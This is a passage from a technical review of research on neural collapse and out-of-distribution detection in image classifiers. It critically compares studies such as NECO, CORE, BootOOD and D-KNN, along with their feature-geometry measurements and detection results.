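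To compare two networks trained differently, a study needs to measure collapse and the angle between OOD features and the training classes, and check that both networks classify ID images about equally well. Most studies measure OOD detection instead of the angle. Detection can improve without any change in orthogonality if OOD features get shorter or ID features spread out less.

### Enforcing and relaxing collapse

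The idea that collapse helps detection is older than NC5. Haas, Yolland and Rabus linked the two in 2022 through L2 normalisation, which divides each feature by its length so that only its direction affects the class scores. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, credit them with showing that normalisation induces collapse and so improves the separation of ID from OOD data. Yang and colleagues describe the same work in almost the opposite way, saying that nearly collapsed features harm detection and that normalisation partly repairs the damage. The 2022 paper's title fits the first description better, because it links collapse and normalisation with "improved" detection. Normalisation also removes differences in length, so a gain in detection can't be credited to collapse alone.

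Harun and colleagues tried to control collapse directly. They trained a VGG17, a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer (ViT-T) on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. Each network had an encoder, followed by a two-layer projector and a linear classifier. They discouraged collapse in the encoder with an entropy penalty,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \min_{i\neq n} \|\bar z_n - \bar z_i\| ,$$

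where $\bar z_n$ is the encoder's output for image $n$, scaled to length 1, and $N$ is the number of images in the batch. The penalty grows without limit as two outputs approach each other, so it works against NC1.

They encouraged collapse in the projector by normalising its output and freezing its weights in the form of a simplex ETF. For a layer of width $D$, the canonical weight matrix is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{D}{D-1}}\left(I - \tfrac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right).$$

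Multiplying a vector by this matrix subtracts the average coordinate from every coordinate and rescales the result slightly. The simplex has $D$ vectors, one for each output of the layer, whereas NC2 describes the $C$ class means. Freezing the weights therefore doesn't determine the angles between those means, and the features have to be measured to find out whether they collapse.

In the VGG17, the projector collapsed more strongly than the encoder, with an NC1 of 0.393 against 2.175 (lower NC1 means stronger collapse). The projector also detected OOD data better, with an FPR95 of 65.1% against 87.6%, averaged over eight OOD datasets. The same was true in the ResNet-18 (69.7% against 86.2%) and the ViT-T (83.2% against 90.9%), while the encoder's features transferred better to new classes. Across the layers of a VGG17, NC1 and detection error had a correlation of 0.77.

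These comparisons are between layers of one network, and layers differ in more than their degree of collapse. The VGG17's projector also classified ID images better than its encoder, with an error of 12.6% against 15.5%. Harun and colleagues also trained several variants of the VGG17, which come closer to an intervention.

| VGG17 variant | NC1 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no projector | 0.766 | 94.9% |
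| Frozen projector, no L2 normalisation | 0.579 | 68.9% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| Frozen projector, full method | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Frozen projector with one layer | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Wider frozen projector | 0.320 | 69.7% |

FPR95 falls between some rows of the table and rises between others. If collapse drove detection, it would fall steadily down the table. The two most collapsed variants detect worse than the full method. The one-layer projector has almost the same NC1 as the full method, but its FPR95 is 22 points higher. The full method left the ViT-T slightly less collapsed than the ordinary network (2.748 against 2.467) but still lowered FPR95 from 90.2% to 83.2%.

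The best evidence for a causal effect comes from comparing two VGG17s, one trained with L2 normalisation and one without. Their ID errors are almost equal (12.6% and 12.7%), and the more collapsed network detects better by about 4 points. But the two also differ in whether feature length can affect the class scores. Freezing the projector improved detection more, from 74.0% to 65.1% (lower is better), but this is weaker evidence because it also cut the ID error from 15.1% to 12.6%.

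The ordinary networks are a poor baseline. Random guessing gives an FPR95 of 95%, and the ordinary VGG17 and ResNet-18 scored 94.9% and 97.4%. By this metric the detection score was useless on them, so part of the improvement may come from fixing whatever made it fail.

Harun and colleagues detected OOD data with the energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class scores. It depends only on the class scores, so OOD features could move far in directions perpendicular to the weight vectors without changing it. Harun and colleagues compared collapse, detection and transfer, but did not measure the angle between OOD features and the class subspace.

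Two further variants suggest that any benefit of collapse is limited to the layer that feeds the detector. Adding the entropy penalty, which works against collapse in the encoder, lowered FPR95 at the projector from 67.5% to 65.1%. Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the other images in the batch, weakened collapse in the encoder (from 1.40 to 2.18, where higher means less collapse) and lowered FPR95 from 69.5% to 65.1%.

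### Tightening the classes

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports the opposite effect from a different intervention. Ray trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each training feature towards the centre of its class. CenterLoss acts directly on NC1 but does nothing to arrange the classes at equal angles. It raised the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them from 2.5 to 7.5, and accuracy rose slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%. But the average AUROC over three OOD datasets fell from 94.83% to 93.66%.

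The difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Ray repeated the CenterLoss version with five random seeds, and its average AUROC ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. The version without CenterLoss had only one run. That run scored higher than all five CenterLoss runs, but this would happen by chance one time in six if CenterLoss had no effect.

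Another comparison in the same experiment shows that such differences mean little. Ray's detector includes a small network trained on some images from SVHN, one of the OOD test sets. Leaving those images out of the training should make SVHN harder to detect, but the AUROC on SVHN rose from 91.63% to 92.22%.

Ray's detector measures Mahalanobis distance, which compares a feature's distance from a class mean with the usual variation in that direction. With $\hat h = h/\|h\|$, the means $\hat\mu_c$ of the normalised training features and their within-class covariance $\Sigma$, it is

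$$d_c(h) = (\hat h - \hat\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\hat h - \hat\mu_c) .$$

The small network takes as input the smallest of these distances, the largest cosine between the feature and a class mean, and the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The features combine the outputs of an early stage and the last stage of the ResNet, so they aren't the features NC5 refers to.

Ray suggests that CenterLoss reduces the space between classes and makes $\Sigma$ hard to invert reliably. The first suggestion fits poorly with the measured ratio, since the gaps between classes grew relative to the spread within them. The formula allows another explanation. Tightening the classes can do harm if it shrinks the variance of the training features most in the directions where new ID images still vary, because the detector would then count ordinary variation as a sign of OOD data. This requires more than one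 direction, since in a single direction $\Sigma$ only sets a scale and doesn't change which inputs look most unusual.

*Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tests tightening more directly, using a penalty that turns each ID feature towards the weight vector of its class. Wu and colleagues added the penalty to networks that were also learning from a set of outlier images. On its own, it raised average FPR95 from 3.36% to 3.62% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.77% to 39.91% on CIFAR-100. They explain that the penalty controls only the ID features and has little effect on how far OOD features lie from them.

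Harun's and Ray's results don't contradict each other outright. Harun and colleagues changed the architecture and the length of the features along with collapse, and scored inputs by the classifier's outputs. Ray kept the architecture the same, normalised the features in both versions, and scored inputs mainly by distance. When the only change is a pull on the ID features, as in Ray's experiment and Wu and colleagues' penalty, detection gets slightly worse or stays the same. This counts against the idea that tighter classes by themselves push OOD features away, but both effects are small and neither comparison includes OOD angles.

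### Imposing orthogonality

Wu and colleagues' main experiment does measure angles. They wanted OOD features to be orthogonal to the classifier's weight vectors and added a loss to make them so. For an OOD feature $h$, this separation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Sep}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \left|\frac{\langle w_c, h\rangle}{\|w_c\|\,\|h\|}\right| .$$

It resembles OrthoDev but uses the weight vectors instead of the class means and a single OOD feature instead of the average. It therefore targets the strictest reading of NC5, in which each OOD feature is orthogonal.

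The loss needs OOD images during training. For the CIFAR experiments, Wu and colleagues drew 300,000 from a large collection of small photographs and tested on five other datasets. They took a WideResNet-40-2, a ResNet variant with wider layers, from about halfway through an ordinary 200-epoch run and trained it for another 50 epochs. For all 50, they used outlier exposure, an older method that trains the network to give every class the same probability on OOD images. They added the separation loss and the penalty on ID features in the last 25.

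The table shows their measurements on ID data and on OOD data not used in training. The last column is the error in reconstructing a feature from the weight vectors alone.

| Training | Data | Cosine with predicted class's weight vector | Cosine with class mean | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ID | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | OOD | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Outlier exposure | ID | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
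| Outlier exposure | OOD | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| All losses | ID | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| All losses | OOD | 0.00003 | 0.31 | 0.86 |

After ordinary training, OOD features are far from orthogonal to the training classes. The fraction of a feature's length that lies in the span of the weight vectors is at least its cosine with any one of them, so for OOD features this fraction is at least 47% on average. If the measurements come from the CIFAR-10 network, as Wu and colleagues' feature plots do, a random direction in its 128 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.14 with the best-matching weight vector. If the reconstruction error is a fraction of the feature's length, an error of 0.32 means about 95% of the length lies in the span, which is close to what Abrahao found in a ResNet-18.

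The ordinary network had not fully collapsed, however. The cosine between an ID feature and its weight vector was 0.69, but it would be 0.95 with ten perpendicular class means of equal length and exact NC3. The measurements therefore show how far a typical trained classifier is from orthogonality, but not what happens as collapse becomes complete.

Outlier exposure alone produced much of the separation, although it constrains only the outputs. It lowered the OOD cosine with the class mean from 0.81 to 0.49 and raised the reconstruction error from 0.32 to 0.83. Adding the separation loss raised the reconstruction error only a little more. Outlier exposure can be expected to have this effect because the result of Lanzillotta and colleagues on equal average scores also applies to a single image. If a fully collapsed network has no constants in its last layer, any image that gets exactly uniform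 probabilities has a feature orthogonal to the class subspace.

A feature that points along a weight vector still gets nearly uniform probabilities if it is short enough, so nearly uniform probabilities don't guarantee orthogonality. The separation loss removes the effect of length by dividing by it, and it reduced the average cosine with the predicted class's weight vector from 0.32 to practically zero.

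An average of 0.00003 probably includes some cancellation between positive and negative cosines. The cosine with the predicted class's weight vector can be negative because, when the inner products are nearly equal, the constants $b_c$ can determine which class the network predicts. The reconstruction error also suggests cancellation. If 0.86 is again a fraction of length, about half of each OOD feature's length remains inside the span of the weights, so the individual features are still not orthogonal.

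The cosine with the class mean also stayed well above zero, at 0.31. This is close to 0.32, the cosine a feature pointing along the global mean would have with each of ten perpendicular, equally long class means. The match may be a coincidence, but the result illustrates that a loss can achieve the centred version of orthogonality almost perfectly, on average, without achieving the uncentred version, which Ben Ammar and colleagues used to state NC5.

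The separation loss would have had little effect if ordinary training already made each OOD feature orthogonal, so ordinary training evidently leaves OOD features far from orthogonal. The effect also shows that a network can make OOD features more orthogonal without losing accuracy. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with all the losses reached 76.10% accuracy, compared with 76.04% for outlier exposure alone. Wu and colleagues didn't measure an ordinarily trained network at several epochs, so OOD features might still move towards orthogonality during ordinary training but stop far short of it.

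Adding the separation loss to outlier exposure lowered average FPR95 from 3.36% to 2.65% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.77% to 33.30% on CIFAR-100. Adding the penalty on ID features lowered these further, to 2.49% and 29.47%. That penalty helped only when combined with the separation loss. AUROC on CIFAR-10 barely changed, from 99.02% to 98.93%. FPR95 improved little when the unseen classes resembled the training classes, falling from 25.05% to 24.60% for a CIFAR-10 network tested on CIFAR-100.

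Wu and colleagues also replaced the angular losses with distance-based ones, which pushed OOD features away from the weight vectors and pulled ID features towards them. With these losses, average FPR95 was 4.63% on CIFAR-10 and 43.20% on CIFAR-100, worse than with outlier exposure alone. Training on angle therefore worked better than training on distance in this setting.

### Feature width

The separation loss needs spare dimensions, meaning dimensions outside the span of the class weight vectors. There are $p - C$ of these if the weight vectors are linearly independent, and there may be none if $p$ is smaller than $C$. Wu and colleagues' networks differ in how many spare dimensions they have, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether width limits what the loss can do.

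| ID data | Network | Feature dimensions | Spare dimensions | FPR95, outlier exposure | FPR95, all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-40-1 | 64 | 0 | 46.41% | 44.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-40-2 | 128 | 28 | 37.77% | 29.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 512 | 412 | 56.96% | 50.34% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B | 768 | 0 | 57.51% | 56.88% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 1,048 | 59.66% | 56.73% |

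On both datasets, the network with no spare dimensions gains the least. The two WideResNets are the best comparison because they differ only in width, and the wider one gains 8.3 points while the narrower one gains 2.2. But going from 28 spare dimensions to 412 brings no further benefit, so a modest surplus seems to be enough.

The WideResNet-40-2 is wider in every layer, so it may also have learned better features for other reasons. Its FPR95 was already almost 9 points lower with outlier exposure alone. The table also covers only orthogonality imposed by a loss, so it can't show whether wider networks become more orthogonal on their own. A study of that would need to correct for chance, because a wider network would look more orthogonal even before training.

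### Separating by length

In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that strict orthogonality is the wrong aim for near OOD. A picture of an unseen animal may share traits with two known animals, and its feature vector would then lie between their class means. They therefore train the network to give OOD inputs shorter feature vectors than ID inputs, measured from the global mean.

BootOOD uses no real OOD images. It mixes the features of two ID images from different classes, $\lambda h_i + (1-\lambda) h_j$, and treats the result as OOD. If the centred class means form a simplex ETF and have length $m$, a mixture of two of them has the squared length

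$$m^2\left[1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\left(1+\tfrac{1}{C-1}\right)\right] .$$

For ten classes, the midpoint between two class means is 67% as long as either mean. It also lies entirely within the class subspace, so these artificial OOD features are as far from orthogonal to that subspace as possible.

Even so, BootOOD keeps a mild angular penalty, with the same formula as Wu and colleagues' separation loss. The penalty can't reach zero while the ID features stay collapsed on their weight vectors, because the midpoint between two classes has a cosine of 0.67 with both their weight vectors. On CIFAR-100, removing the penalty lowered AUROC by 0.7%, and removing the losses on length lowered it by 4.2%. Skipping the initial stage, in which the network trains until it collapses, lowered AUROC by 2.6%. This only weakly supports the view that collapse helps, because skipping the stage also changes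 when the extra losses begin.

The explanation in terms of length also has problems. It is unclear how the loss would teach the network to shorten OOD features, because the algorithm as written scales each mixture to length 1 and then assigns it one of several target distances at random. Using feature length alone as the score, BootOOD reached an AUROC of 92.40% on near OOD for CIFAR-10 but only 43.09% for CIFAR-100, which is worse than guessing. Its reported result for CIFAR-100, 83.09%, uses the entropy of the predicted probabilities as the score instead.

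For their CIFAR-100 network, Wang, Qin and colleagues plotted the largest cosine between an image's feature vector and any weight vector. This cosine was consistently higher for ID than for OOD images. The difference is only relative, and they trained the network with an angular penalty, so the result is little evidence of what ordinary training does.

### Restoring lost directions

Yang and colleagues had the opposite aim to Harun and colleagues. They changed the training to try to restore the directions that networks lose when all their training images come from one domain.

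Their argument concerns detectors that compare distances. Write $P$ for the projection onto the class subspace and $P_\perp$ for the projection onto its orthogonal complement. For any two features $z$ and $z'$,

$$\|z-z'\|^2 - \|Pz-Pz'\|^2 = \|P_\perp(z-z')\|^2 \le 2\|P_\perp z\|^2 + 2\|P_\perp z'\|^2 .$$

If both ID and OOD features have only small components outside the class subspace, distances between features depend almost entirely on their positions within it. An OOD input whose features lie close to a training class within the subspace is then hard to detect by distance.

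The proposed remedy, teacher-guided training, uses a second network, DINOv2, which learned from varied images without labels. The method removes from DINOv2's features the directions that distinguish the training classes, and trains the new network to predict what remains while also training it on its ordinary classification task. After training, the method discards DINOv2 and the part of the new network that made these predictions.

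To measure the effect, they computed the effective rank,

$$r_{\mathrm{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\right),$$

where $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the features' variance along principal component $i$. If the variance is spread evenly over $k$ directions, the effective rank is $k$. It rose in 39 of 40 data splits, for example from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue, from 8.1 to 15.9 on satellite images and from 4.5 to 47.0 on yoga poses. For ResNet-50 networks facing images from other domains, average FPR95 fell by 11.6 points with Mahalanobis distance, 12.9 with the distance to the nearest training features and 10.8 with ViM, the residual-based detector.

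In the teacher-guided study, weaker collapse accompanies better detection, the reverse of Harun and colleagues' conclusion. The two studies use different detection scores and alter collapse in different ways. Teacher-guided training also adds directions that carry information about the image's domain, so the improvement may come from that information more than from the weaker collapse. The teacher-guided study does not test NC5 directly, because it measures how far OOD features extend outside the class subspace rather than their angle to it.

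In another experiment, networks started from DINOv2's weights and were then trained on a single domain. Their effective rank fell over the epochs, and FPR95 tended to rise. Ordinary training in this setting therefore made OOD inputs harder to separate, the opposite of what one would expect from NC5.

Without any such training, DINOv2's features gave an FPR95 of 1.09% for images from other domains, but 81.21% for unseen classes from the same domain. Features with many directions outside the class subspace can therefore clearly separate images from other domains but barely separate an unseen class of tissue from the known ones.

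## Indirect evidence from detectors on finished models

Detectors are a less direct test of ID/OOD orthogonality. Researchers design a score on the assumption that OOD features are orthogonal to the class structure, apply it to a finished network and take good detection as support for the assumption. If every OOD feature is nearly perpendicular to the class subspace and ID features are not, the NECO ratio is close to zero for OOD inputs and well above zero for ID inputs, so its AUROC should be close to 100%. A low AUROC, measured with the right subspace, is therefore evidence against the strictest reading of NC5, but a high AUROC is much weaker evidence for it.

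### Why good detection proves little

AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the inputs, so any consistent difference between ID and OOD features is enough for a high AUROC. If every ID image had a NECO ratio of 0.999 and every OOD image had one of 0.99, detection would be perfect even though the OOD features were only 8 degrees from the subspace. Abrahao's ResNet-18 had a similar pattern on average.

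The AUROC of a finished network also doesn't show whether OOD features turned towards the orthogonal complement during training or were there from the start.

How well detectors work does not show whether the average OOD feature is orthogonal to the class subspace. If OOD images scatter evenly over the class means, every detector misses them, even though their centred average is orthogonal to that subspace. Detection can also be excellent when the average is not orthogonal, as when OOD images all lean towards one class but share some unusual component.

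Detection scores that don't use orthogonality often do just as well. Ben Ammar and colleagues report that their detector, NECO, reached an average AUROC of 90.45% on near OOD and 96.58% on far OOD with a ViT-B on the OpenOOD test sets for ImageNet. The energy score, which uses only the class scores, reached 90.50% and 96.10%. However, NECO had a lower FPR95 on near OOD, at 36% against 41%.

A detector's success doesn't confirm the geometry that inspired it, because a detector based on nearly the opposite assumption can also work. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also starts from neural collapse, but it models a hard OOD feature as an ID feature plus a small deviation outside the leading principal components. Such a feature is nearly parallel to the ID feature, so it can't also be orthogonal to the class structure. The paper's detector, D-KNN, reached an average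 AUROC of 96.6% over seven OOD datasets on a CIFAR-10 network.

### NECO on ImageNet

Ben Ammar and colleagues tested their detector on four ImageNet classifiers: a ViT-B, a ResNet-50, SwinV2-B, and DeiT-B. SwinV2-B is a transformer that merges image patches in stages, and DeiT-B has much the same design as ViT-B but a different training recipe. The OOD data were the five datasets from their ImageNet checkpoint experiment. The table gives the average AUROC for the NECO ratio alone, the ratio multiplied by the largest class score, the largest class score alone, and the residual alone.

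| Network | Feature dimensions | Ratio alone | Largest class score alone | Ratio times largest score | Residual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 768 | 91.51% | 92.99% | 94.05% | 90.85% |
| SwinV2-B | 1,024 | 78.31% | 76.75% | 80.56% | 73.47% |
| DeiT-B | 768 | 60.10% | 75.86% | 77.44% | 77.18% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 71.85% | 69.54% | 78.89% | 73.48% |

The product of the ratio and the largest class score does better than either alone on all four networks. It beats the largest class score by between 1.1 points, on the ViT-B, and 9.4 points, on the ResNet-50. But only the ratio's performance alone bears on orthogonality, and on the ViT-B and the DeiT-B the ratio does worse than the largest class score.

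The good result on the ViT-B is hard to attribute to orthogonality, because its thousand class means may span all 768 dimensions, leaving no direction orthogonal to all of them. The ratio reached 91.51% with 140 to 490 principal components, depending on the OOD dataset. OOD features in this network evidently have a smaller share of their length in the leading components than ID features do, and that difference is enough for detection.

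On the DeiT-B, the ratio alone had an FPR95 of 95.8% on ImageNet-O and 96.7% on textures, which is no better than guessing. The network classifies ImageNet images about as accurately as the SwinV2-B (81.8% versus 81.2%), so good classification doesn't guarantee that the ratio will separate ID from OOD data. As with the ViT-B, however, the class means may leave no room for orthogonal features, so this failure is weak evidence about networks with spare dimensions.

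The ResNet-50 does have spare dimensions, since its class subspace takes up at most 999 of 2,048. The ratio alone reached an AUROC of 84.9% on textures but only 60.4% on the SUN scenes, where its FPR95 was 96.8%. If every scene's feature were nearly orthogonal to the class subspace, a ratio computed for that subspace would have separated the scenes easily. This is evidence against the strictest reading in this network, though Ben Ammar and colleagues do not list how many components they used for the ResNet-50. If they used many more than 999, the ratio could miss features orthogonal to the class subspace.

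The factor that contributes most to the product also varies by OOD dataset. On SUN, the product gave the ResNet-50 an AUROC of 75.6%, close to the 74.1% of the largest class score alone. On ImageNet-O, the ratio alone reached 71.0%, higher than both the product (69.8%) and the largest class score alone (51.2%).

Ben Ammar and colleagues offer two explanations for why the ratio is weak without the largest class score. One is that vision transformers have too few feature dimensions for a thousand class means to form a simplex ETF. The other is that DeiT-B is trained with distillation, in which a network learns partly from another network's outputs, and they suggest this might hinder collapse.

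The number of dimensions can't be the main reason. ViT-B and DeiT-B both have 768, but multiplying by the largest class score raises AUROC by 2.5 points on ViT-B and 17.3 on DeiT-B. The ResNet-50 has more than enough dimensions for the simplex and still gains 7.0 points. Distillation could still be the reason, but Ben Ammar and colleagues report no collapse measurements for the DeiT-B. Training the same network with and without distillation, and measuring collapse in both, would test this.

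The residual column points to another factor, the length of the features. For the same subspace and the same origin,

$$\mathrm{NECO}(h)^2 + \left(\frac{\mathrm{Residual}(h)}{\|h\|}\right)^2 = 1 ,$$

so the ratio and the residual differ only in whether they divide by the feature's length. On the DeiT-B the residual reached an AUROC of 77.18% and the ratio 60.10%. The two detectors did not use the same origin or the same number of components, so the comparison is rough. It does suggest that OOD features in this network differ from ID features more in length than in direction.

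### The number of components

Another problem for the link between NECO and orthogonality is that, on CIFAR, NECO worked best with far more principal components than the class subspace has dimensions. The table also gives the ratio that a feature pointing in a random direction would have.

| Training set | Network | Class subspace, at most | OOD data | Best number of components | Ratio of a random direction |
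|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B | 9 | CIFAR-100 | 40 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B | 9 | SVHN | 100 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 9 | CIFAR-100 | 130 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 9 | SVHN | 250 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B | 99 | CIFAR-10 | 130 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B | 99 | SVHN | 260 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 99 | CIFAR-10 | 150 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 99 | SVHN | 470 | 0.96 |

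The last row is the most extreme case. With 470 of 512 components, the ratio falls below 1 only because of the 42 directions in which the training features vary least. A low ratio means that an unusually large share of an image's feature lies in those directions, but it gives almost no information about how much lies in the 99-dimensional class subspace.

Ben Ammar and colleagues observe that detection hardly changes once the number of components passes a threshold, which they suggest approximates the dimension of the simplex ETF. But NC2 fixes that dimension at $C-1$. It is a property of the network and its training classes, so it can't depend on the OOD data. The best number of components does vary with the OOD data. It rose from 130 to 250 when SVHN replaced CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet it ranged from 70 for ImageNet-O to 670 for Places365 with SwinV2-B.

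A more likely explanation is that the within-class variation in the extra components helps detection. New ID images vary in some of the same ways as the training images, so including these components raises their ratios. OOD images may vary in other ways, so their ratios would rise less. Detection would then depend partly on within-class variation, which would vanish if collapse were complete.

The tuning also makes the results look better than a user could expect. Ben Ammar and colleagues chose the number of components separately for each combination of network, training set and OOD dataset, taking the value with the lowest FPR95. A user can't do this without knowing which OOD inputs will arrive. They argue that one value per network and training set would still work well, because performance varies fairly little with the number of components. Even so, small leads are hard to interpret,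 such as NECO's average AUROC of 91.27% against 90.71% for their version of null space analysis, both for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Peng and colleagues ran NECO on a ResNet-50 and got an average AUROC of 74.8% over the same five ImageNet test sets, about 4 points below Ben Ammar and colleagues' original result. Results on individual datasets differed much more. AUROC was 69.4% on iNaturalist, compared with 87.9% originally, but 95.7% on textures, compared with 88.1%. Such large differences in both directions suggest that the two teams used different networks, settings or both.

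### ID structure beyond the predicted class

At complete collapse, a centred ID feature has no part perpendicular to its class's weight vector. Real features do, and a detector from 2026 relies on it. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, split each feature according to the class $\hat y$ that the network predicts:

$$h_\parallel = \frac{\langle h,\ w_{\hat y}\rangle}{\|w_{\hat y}\|^2}\, w_{\hat y}, \qquad h_\perp = h - h_\parallel .$$

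CORE averages $h_\perp$ over the training images in each class to get a typical direction for that class. About 13 images per class were enough on ImageNet. For a new image, CORE computes the cosine between the image's $h_\perp$ and the typical direction of its predicted class. It then puts this cosine and the energy score on the same scale and adds them.

ID images had a higher average cosine than OOD images in all five networks tested. The difference, called the alignment gap, was 0.267 for a ViT-B and 0.325 for a Swin-B, both trained on ImageNet, and between 0.048 and 0.086 for the three convolutional networks.

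The cosine also works as a detector without the energy score. The table gives average AUROC over eight OOD datasets per network.

| Training set | Network | Cosine alone | Energy alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-40-2 | 76.3% | 77.2% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 84.3% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B | 82.3% | 79.3% | 84.3% |
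| ImageNet | Swin-B | 88.2% | 84.0% | 90.7% |

A wider alignment gap doesn't mean better detection across architectures. The ResNet-50's gap was 0.086, about a third of the ViT-B's, but the cosine alone detected OOD images slightly better on the ResNet-50. The ResNet's non-negative features may explain the smaller gap. They all share a large common part, the global mean, which raises the cosine for ID and OOD images alike and leaves less room for a gap.

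Yang and colleagues describe $h_\perp$ as the part of the feature that the classifier discards, but this is true only for the score of the predicted class. For example, the feature of a dog picture might have a component that points towards the cat class and away from the lorry class. If that component is perpendicular to the dog weight vector, CORE includes it in $h_\perp$, even though it changes the cat and lorry scores and lies inside the class subspace. With ten classes, the class subspace has nine dimensions, and removing the dog direction leaves eight.

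A short calculation shows that the structure CORE finds can't consist of separate average directions outside the class subspace. Write $P_\perp$ for the projection onto the orthogonal complement of that subspace. The centred class means lie inside the subspace by definition, so

$$P_\perp\,\mu_c = P_\perp(\mu_c-\mu_G) + P_\perp\,\mu_G = P_\perp\,\mu_G .$$

Outside the class subspace, every class therefore has the same average. If the weight vectors also lined up exactly with the centred means, and the global mean were perpendicular to them, the average $h_\perp$ of every class would be $\mu_G$. The class-specific directions are a sign that the weight vectors and the class means have not lined up, that the global mean is not perpendicular to the weight vectors, or both.

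The feature dimensions of the two transformers, the networks with the widest alignment gaps, support this reading. The ViT-B's weight vectors can span its entire feature space, leaving no part of it for the classifier to discard. The Swin-B has 1,024 feature dimensions and 1,000 weight vectors, so as few as 24 dimensions may lie outside their span.

CORE nevertheless complicates the picture behind NECO, in which each ID feature lies along its own class's direction in the class subspace and OOD features lie elsewhere. ID features have further regular structure that differs between classes. An OOD image can fail to match this structure even if its feature lies entirely inside the class subspace, so CORE could detect it without any orthogonality. The number of components that NECO needs suggests that ID features also vary outside the class subspace, so a feature that lies partly outside it isn't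 necessarily OOD.

To find out how much of CORE's signal comes from outside the class subspace, one could project out all the weight vectors and centred class means from the features, then look for differences between ID and OOD images in what remains. Any differences would have to be in how the features vary, because the class averages no longer differ there.

### Simple images that some detectors miss

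Peng and colleagues found that some detectors handle complicated OOD images well but fail on very simple ones, such as handwritten digits. They attribute this to neural collapse. In a collapsed network, differences along the leading principal components dominate the distance between two features, so an unusual residual barely affects it.

D-KNN scales each feature to length 1, splits it into a part in the leading components and a residual, and finds the distance from each part to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images. It then rescales both distances by their mean and standard deviation on ID data and adds them with fixed weights. The table shows results for a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-100, with MNIST digits as OOD data.

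| Detector | What it uses | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | class scores | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| D-KNN | distances in both parts of the feature | 2.3% | 99.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | distances between whole features | 31.3% | 95.4% |
| ViM | residual length and class scores | 97.0% | 66.8% |
| Mahalanobis | distances to class means | 100.0% | 43.4% |

Not all the detectors fail on the digits, since the energy score separates them from ID images almost perfectly. ViM's failure is the most informative about orthogonality. ViM ranks images by the length of the residual, times a constant, minus the energy score. Since the energy score alone separates the digits so well, ViM can do this badly only if the digits' residuals are clearly shorter than those of ID images.

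ViM's result counts against the digits having features of ordinary length that are orthogonal to the leading components, because such features would have long residuals. The digits' features must be short, lie mostly within the leading components, or both. Their low energy scores fit with short features, which would get low class scores whatever their direction. ViM's result doesn't distinguish short features orthogonal to the leading components from short features within them, but a histogram of the digits' NECO ratios would.

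Giving the residual more weight can also make detection worse. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, D-KNN raised the average AUROC from 83.9% for plain nearest neighbours to 85.2%, but lowered the AUROC on ImageNet-O from 84.0% to 79.1%.

Peng and colleagues support their method with a theorem, which states that the risk of error tends to zero as collapse becomes complete. They assume that the average score of OOD inputs exceeds that of ID inputs by at least a fixed amount $\Delta$. If $\sigma_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the standard deviation of the ID scores and the threshold lies $\Delta/2$ above their mean, Chebyshev's inequality gives

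$$\text{share of ID inputs wrongly flagged} \ \le\ \frac{4\,\sigma_{\mathrm{in}}^2}{\Delta^2} ,$$

which vanishes as $\sigma_{\mathrm{in}}$ does. The proof leaves out the OOD inputs that the detector misses. The same inequality bounds their share by $4\sigma_{\mathrm{out}}^2/\Delta^2$, where $\sigma_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the standard deviation of the OOD scores, and nothing in neural collapse makes this small. The theorem also assumes a fixed gap between ID and OOD data, much as the theorem in *NECO* assumes orthogonality, so it doesn't show that collapse produces the gap.

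### Collapse, architecture or pretraining

ViT-B gave the best results of the transformers that Ben Ammar and colleagues tested. They suggest that it may be more collapsed than the others, but add that this needs further testing. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of collapse, because the networks differ in several other ways. For example, ViT-B received images 384 pixels wide, compared with 224 for SwinV2-B and DeiT-B, and the researchers acknowledge that the larger images may have helped.

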